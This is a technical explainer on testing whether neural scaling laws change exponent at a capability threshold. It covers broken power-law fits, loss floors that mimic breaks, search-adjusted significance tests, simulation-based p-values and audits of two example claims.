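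Outsiders cannot check the inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

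## How should a claim of a change at a threshold be tested?

To test whether scaling changes at a threshold, researchers need training runs on both sides of it, plus larger runs to predict. They can then check whether a law with one exponent or a law whose exponent changes better predicts the larger runs. Several ordinary features of a scaling study can look like a change. One is the loss floor, which is easy to overlook and can make a law with a constant exponent seem to lose three quarters of its slope.

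### Seven steps

These steps are for a claim about loss, but they also work for test scores with small changes.

1. Write the claim as an equation with one exponent before the threshold and another after it.
2. Fix the threshold with a named test, separate from the text used to measure loss, before looking at the loss curve.
3. Name the resource on the horizontal axis (parameters, training tokens, training compute or compute per answer) and say how to count it.
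4. Train one family of models on both sides of the threshold, with the same data, architecture, context length and ratio of tokens to parameters.
5. Train each size with several random seeds.
6. Fit two laws to all but the largest runs: a single power law with a floor, and a power law with a floor and a break.
7. Compare the two laws' predictions for the largest runs.

For training compute C and a threshold at compute T, the equation in step 1 is

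L = E + A·C^(−α₁) below T

L = E + A·T^(−α₁)·(C/T)^(−α₂) above T

The two curves meet at T, so the loss does not jump there. The claim is that α₂ differs from α₁. If they are equal, the second curve reduces to the first.

If the whole curve instead shifts at T, the coefficient A changes but the exponent does not. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that architecture and data change only the coefficients of scaling laws, not the exponents. If so, a new ability probably wouldn't change the exponent either. The hypothesis implies an exponent of one third for model size, close to the 0.348 in the refitted Chinchilla law. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers, the exponent rose by about a third, which counts against the hypothesis.

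Step 2 keeps the researcher from choosing the threshold to suit the result. Suppose T is the compute at which a family of models first solves half of 1,000 arithmetic problems. The arithmetic answers determine T, while the loss is measured on web text. A researcher who instead puts T where the loss curve bends most will nearly always find some bend.

### What has to stay the same

Models trained with equal compute can have very different losses if their ratios of tokens to parameters differ. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their refit all used about 10¹⁹ FLOP and had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. Someone looking for breaks in loss against compute could easily mistake these high losses for a change at that scale.

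Running out of new text can also bend a scaling curve. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey, cites a finding that training on repeated text works well for up to four passes, and that further passes stop helping after about 16. If larger models need more passes than smaller ones, their loss will fall more slowly, regardless of their capabilities.

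Context length matters because the usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, leaves out attention. If a developer trains the larger models on longer sequences, 6ND will understate their compute by more than it does for the smaller models, and returns will seem to improve where the sequences get longer. The researcher therefore needs to include attention in the count or keep sequences short for all models.

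The way a model is enlarged can affect the measured exponent. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) measured the exponent between neighboring sizes of small image-recognition models. In one design, it fell from 0.44 to 0.08 and then rose to 0.23 as the layers got wider. One suggested cause is that widths have to be whole numbers, so the narrowest part of the network grows in jumps. Comparing just two neighboring sizes would have given very different exponents depending on the pair chosen.

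If researchers train only one seed per model size, they can't distinguish a change in scaling from a lucky run like those Zhao and colleagues found in small transformers.

### The broken power law, term by term

For step 6, a researcher can use the formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed for a power law with n breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

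The symbol ∏ means that the formula multiplies together one factor for each break, numbered i = 1 to n. The other symbols are:

- y, the measure of performance, such as loss or error rate, and x, the resource.
- a, the limit that y approaches with unlimited resources. For loss, this is the floor.
- b, the height of the first stretch of the curve on log-log axes.
- c₀, the exponent of that first stretch.
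- dᵢ, the value of x at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ, the change in the exponent at that break. After the first break, the exponent is c₀ + c₁.
- fᵢ, how gradual the break is.

The factor for a single break has almost no effect when x is far below d, because (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero and the factor is close to one. When x is far above d, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the factor is roughly (x/d)^(−c), which adds c to the exponent. In between, the exponent changes gradually, with about 9% of the change complete at x = d/10^f and about 91% at x = d × 10^f. A break with f = 0.5 therefore covers roughly a tenfold range of x, and one with f = 2 covers a 10,000-fold range.

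With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. On log-log axes it is a chain of nearly straight pieces, which can follow any smooth curve closely if they are short enough. The formula has three constants without breaks, and each break adds three more, so a version with three breaks has twelve. A close fit to a handful of models therefore proves very little.

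Some published examples have few data points. For GPT-3's test scores, Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to seven model sizes and predicted the eighth. Their example for context length has only four lengths, from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, with at least one held out. That leaves at most three points to fit the formula, which has six constants when it includes a single break, so the example is almost no evidence about whether performance breaks at some context length.

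### Does a break improve predictions of loss?

Caballero and colleagues judge the formula mainly by how well it predicts results at larger values of x. Its predictions were the most accurate on 15 of 20 language tasks from a public benchmark, and no other formula was best on more than two. Most of the tasks measure test scores or translation quality, but five measure the loss of ordinary language models as their training data grows. The table gives each formula's typical prediction error on those five.

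| Model size (parameters) | Power law without a floor | Power law with a floor | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.030% | 0.043% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.146% | 0.090% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.092% | 0.079% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.074% | 0.059% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.166% | 0.097% |

In these data, most of the plain power law's error came from leaving out the floor. Adding one made the predictions 10 to 22 times more accurate. A break then improved them by at most another factor of 1.7, and made them worse for the smallest model.

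A constant floor in the loss can be mistaken for a break in the scaling law. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, show that a sum of two power-law terms is mathematically equivalent to a power law with one break. A constant floor is a power-law term with an exponent of zero, so E + A·C^(−α) is a one-break law in which the exponent changes from α to zero. The break comes where the excess loss, A·C^(−α), equals the floor, E. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, this happens at about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the exponent's change takes around eleven orders of magnitude of compute to go from 9% to 91% complete.

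The 2022 paper counts any curve with at least one break as "emergent", so an ordinary scaling law meets that definition if the fit omits the constant a. A fitted break that is extremely gradual and ends in a nearly flat line probably reflects a floor.

### A false alarm with no break

The refitted Chinchilla law, whose floor is 1.8172 nats, shows how large this effect is. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best split is a model with 262 million parameters trained on 6.4 billion tokens. The model's limited size adds 0.569 nats to the floor and the limited training text adds 0.541, for an excess loss of 1.110 and a total loss of 2.927. Repeating the calculation at larger budgets gives the table below. Each slope is the fall in the base-10 logarithm of the loss per tenfold increase in compute, measured from the row above.

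| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Slope of raw loss | Excess loss (nats) | Slope of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.927 | | 1.110 | |
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 0.052 | 0.488 | 0.178 |
| 10²³ | 2.032 | 0.027 | 0.215 | 0.178 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.178 |

Suppose an ability appears at 10²³ FLOP, and the scaling law has the same exponent before and after that point. A researcher who plots raw loss will still find a slope of 0.027 before it and 0.013 after it, and may wrongly conclude that returns to compute have halved.

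Subtracting the floor solves the problem only if the floor is estimated accurately. Its standard error is 0.03 nats, so the next table shows the same calculation with floors two standard errors too low and too high.

| Floor subtracted (nats) | Slope, 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP | Slope, 10²¹ to 10²³ | Slope, 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.757 (too low) | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 1.817 (correct) | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
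| 1.877 (too high) | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.326 |

With the low floor, returns seem to shrink as models grow, while with the high floor they seem to improve sharply at the largest scales, where someone might expect new abilities to speed up progress. A researcher should therefore estimate the floor together with the exponents, and reject the single law only if it doesn't fit the data with any plausible floor.

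The same question arises for the second design in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, whose exponent fell smoothly from 0.23 in models under 100,000 parameters to 0.10 near 5 million. The paper presents this as a broken power law. A single power law with a floor would also produce a steady decline, so the broken law needs to fit the data better than that alternative.

Plotting the residuals, the gaps between measured and fitted loss, can help to test for a change at a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises checking whether they follow a pattern or scatter like noise. A pattern could mean a change of regime, but it could also come from the data mix or poorly tuned training.

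### Why searching for a break changes the statistics

If the researcher fixed the threshold in advance, an ordinary F-test, called a Chow test in this case, can be enough. It measures how much a second slope reduces the squared error, relative to the error that remains, and compares the result with a known distribution.

That distribution no longer applies once the researcher has tried every possible break point and kept the best one. Random noise will make some point look good, and the more points the researcher tries, the better the best one will look. In large samples with no break, the best point in the middle 70% of the data passes the usual 5% cutoff about 40% of the time.

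*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a program with this flaw. The program searches for the best positions for up to five breaks, takes a p-value from the ordinary F distribution, and reports one minus that p-value as its "confidence". It needs only ten observations, so a researcher who ran it on ten model sizes could get a break with very high "confidence" from noise.

A sup-F test accounts for having searched the data for a threshold. It compares the largest F value across all candidate thresholds with the distribution of that maximum when there is no change. If one coefficient can change and candidates in the first and last 15% of the data are excluded, the 5% cutoff rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. The standard cutoffs assume many observations and a linear regression, but a scaling study may have only 30 runs and a floor to estimate, which makes the regression nonlinear.

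For a study like that, simulation is more suitable.

1. Fit the single power law with a floor to the real runs.
2. Use it to generate a few thousand artificial datasets with the same model sizes and token counts, adding noise like the variation between real seeds.
3. Fit both laws to each artificial dataset, with the same search for the best break, and record how much the break improves the fit.
4. Count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

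If 40 of 2,000 artificial datasets show an improvement at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.02. Because the artificial data contain no break, this measures how often the whole procedure, including the search for a break, would find such an improvement by chance. The simulation has to add noise by run, because checkpoints from the same run share a seed and are not independent evidence.

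Besiroglu and colleagues used a different kind of simulation to estimate their standard errors. They refitted the law 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from the real 240, with repeats allowed. This shows how uncertain each constant is, but not how often a search would find a break where none exists.

A placebo test is simpler. It repeats the analysis at thresholds where no ability appeared. In the false alarm above, the raw slope falls by about half whether the supposed threshold is 10²³ or 10²¹ FLOP. A real effect of the ability should be clearly larger at its own threshold than at the placebo thresholds. With 19 placebo thresholds, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, even if the real threshold shows the largest effect.

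### Predicting larger runs

Comparing predictions for held-out runs avoids some of these problems, since extra breaks that fit only noise tend to give bad predictions. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few of the runs meant for fitting, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the runs set aside. A fair final test then needs still larger runs that were not used in that choice.

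Neither law can predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this by training small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each training set size. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but their formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720. Even when they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited seeds, they needed data at 415 examples, almost exactly at the break. A developer whose models are all below a threshold therefore cannot test whether scaling changes there.

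Most scaling laws give one prediction with no measure of its uncertainty, though a flat stretch of curve could mean either that a model has reached its limit or that a sharp improvement is about to begin. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate this uncertainty with a transformer trained on artificial scaling curves. Some of these curves were smooth, some had one to three breaks, and some got worse before improving. Given the first part of a real curve, the transformer predicts a range of likely continuations, and the user doesn't have to specify how many breaks there are.

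This method assumes that no break lies ahead, so a narrow range from it is not evidence that none does. When Lee and colleagues generated falling curves with breaks, they always cut them off after the last break, so the transformer never had to predict a break it had not yet seen. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unseen break, and that allowing for one would make the predictions too vague to use.

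### How scaling studies fit their laws

Checking a published claim also requires details that many papers leave out. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted the details each one provided.

| What the paper provides | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
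| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Only 13 of the papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. The papers that reported how many data points they fitted a law to used between four and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Most papers did not meaningfully check their law, such as by using it to predict the result of a larger run.

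Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist. Authors would state the form of the law and what its variables mean, how they trained the models, how they collected the results (including which checkpoints they used), and how they fitted the curve. For the fit, they would report the measure of error, the fitting algorithm and its starting values.

They then refitted the Chinchilla formula to three sets of runs while varying these decisions, and several of the decisions changed the result. The first set was the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the second came from Porian and colleagues, and the third was their own, with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

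- Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimal ratio below 18 at large budgets, and using only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22.
- The best learning rate was four times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. Using one rate for every size changed the law dramatically.
- Starting the fit to the recovered Chinchilla data from the published 2022 constants gave nearly the same constants back. Starting from 4,500 different points found a better fit elsewhere.
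- Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters changed the predicted optimum greatly.

By contrast, replacing a detailed count of compute with 6ND made no visible difference in these runs.

The result on starting points is the most worrying one for a claim about a threshold. A fitting program can reach different constants from the same data depending on where it starts, so fitting the two sides of a threshold separately could produce two exponents where there is only one. The researcher should fit both sides together with one floor, start from many points, and check that the exponents still differ under other reasonable choices.

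Many of the surveyed papers also take logarithms and fit a straight line, which exaggerates small errors where the values are small. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an error of 0.01 nats is 0.9% of the excess loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP but 11% at 10²⁵. The exponent after a threshold is fitted to the larger models, so it is more sensitive to such errors than the exponent before it.

Some papers report alternative analyses. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), for example, compares single and broken power-law fits, as well as three ways of counting compute.

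### First audit: abilities as phase transitions

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* treats certain emergent abilities as phase transitions, like water freezing. It describes each ability's score with a sigmoid that has a threshold and a sharpness. The abstract reports four main results:

- The sigmoid form held up in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities.
- The complexity of the data explained most of the variation in the thresholds (R² = 0.89), and training dynamics explained most of the variation in sharpness (R² = 0.76).
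- Curves from different architectures fell onto one common curve, which accounted for 94% of the variance.
- Predictions on new data were four times as accurate as those of power laws.

This claim is about test scores, so even if it is right, it implies nothing about the exponent of the loss. A test of it should determine whether the scores show a transition or only an S-shaped curve.

An S-shape needs no transition, because all-or-nothing scoring can produce one. If the loss on each of an answer's k tokens follows a power law, B·C^(−α), the share of fully correct answers is

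score = exp(−k·B·C^(−α))

This has the same form as the formula Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. A well-chosen sigmoid in the logarithm of compute stays within about 4 percentage points of it along the whole curve, so the two would be hard to tell apart with a few model sizes and ordinary test noise.

A simple power law cannot start flat, rise and then level off, so fitting the data better than a power law does is weak evidence of a change at a threshold. The formula above, a broken power law and the method of Wu and Lo would be better comparisons. Wu and Lo's method fits easy and hard questions separately and has public code.

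The common curve is weaker evidence than it seems. If each ability has its own threshold and sharpness, the analyst has already shifted and stretched every curve to fit, and most S-shaped curves will then line up. The relation between data complexity and thresholds is more interesting because it could predict something new. But if the thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, predictions with an R² of 0.89 would still typically be off by about a factor of three in compute. A convincing test would be to predict the threshold of a thirteenth ability before anyone trains a model that reaches it.

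Researchers could partly test such a claim with the public Pythia models by checking whether the probability of the right token jumps within individual runs, as Baherwani and colleagues found for simple copying tasks. If it does, the transition is more than an effect of scoring. If the jumps come at different times in different seeds, the sharpness of a sigmoid fitted to the average partly reflects how much the timing varies, so it is a poor guide to how abruptly any one model changes. The Pythia models are small, so this would work only for simpler abilities.

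### Second audit: "compute needs triple past the threshold"

This invented claim is typical of statements that sound exact but omit the equation. It could mean at least four things.

Such a claim could mean that reaching a given loss takes three times as much compute above the threshold as the old curve implies. The coefficient A would then rise by a factor of 3^0.178, or 1.22. At 10²³ FLOP, that would raise the loss by 0.046 nats, so a model just past the threshold would predict text worse than one just below it. Several runs on each side would reveal such a jump, and none of the studies described earlier reports one.

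A more plausible reading is that, past the threshold, the factor by which compute must grow to halve the excess loss is three times as large as before. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that raises the factor from about 49 to about 146 and lowers the exponent from 0.178 to 0.139. The table shows how much this would affect a model trained with ten times the threshold compute.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Loss at ten times the threshold, one exponent | Loss if the exponent falls to 0.139 | Difference (nats) |
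|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.553 | 2.623 | 0.070 |
| 10²¹ | 2.141 | 2.172 | 0.031 |
| 10²³ | 1.960 | 1.973 | 0.014 |

The difference is easiest to detect at small scales. At 10²³ FLOP it is less than half the standard error of the floor, so a single larger model would not be enough to detect it.

The recovered Chinchilla runs are public, so they are the obvious place to start. The residuals of the single law cluster tightly around zero, which makes a large change within the runs' range unlikely, but Besiroglu and colleagues did not fit a broken law for comparison. If the simulation test found no break in these runs, that would be evidence against a change at the threshold of any ability that appeared within that range, even though nobody outside DeepMind can test the models. The models that Li and colleagues released would allow a more direct check, because a researcher can measure both their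 losses and their scores. The Delphi models would be even better if their losses are available, because they start to solve GSM8K problems within their range of compute.

On a third reading, the claim is about test scores. With the formula used by Krajewski and colleagues and an exponent of 0.3, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes 2.8 times the compute, while raising it from 80% to 90% takes 12 times. The compute multiplier more than quadruples along one smooth curve, so the claim would be true even without a threshold. Published scores from one model family, such as those for GPT-3's eight sizes, are enough to compare the smooth curve with a broken one, though eight points is close to the minimum.

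The last reading is about the compute used to run a model. For Llama-3-70B, attention causes the compute for each token to triple between the start of a text and about position 107,000. Anyone with the model's published dimensions can check this by counting operations. To attribute a rise in compute to a new ability, a researcher would have to give the older and newer models the same prompts, hold the context length fixed, and count the tokens each one writes. If the newer model writes three times as many tokens, the extra compute comes from longer answers, and the scaling law for training is unaffected.
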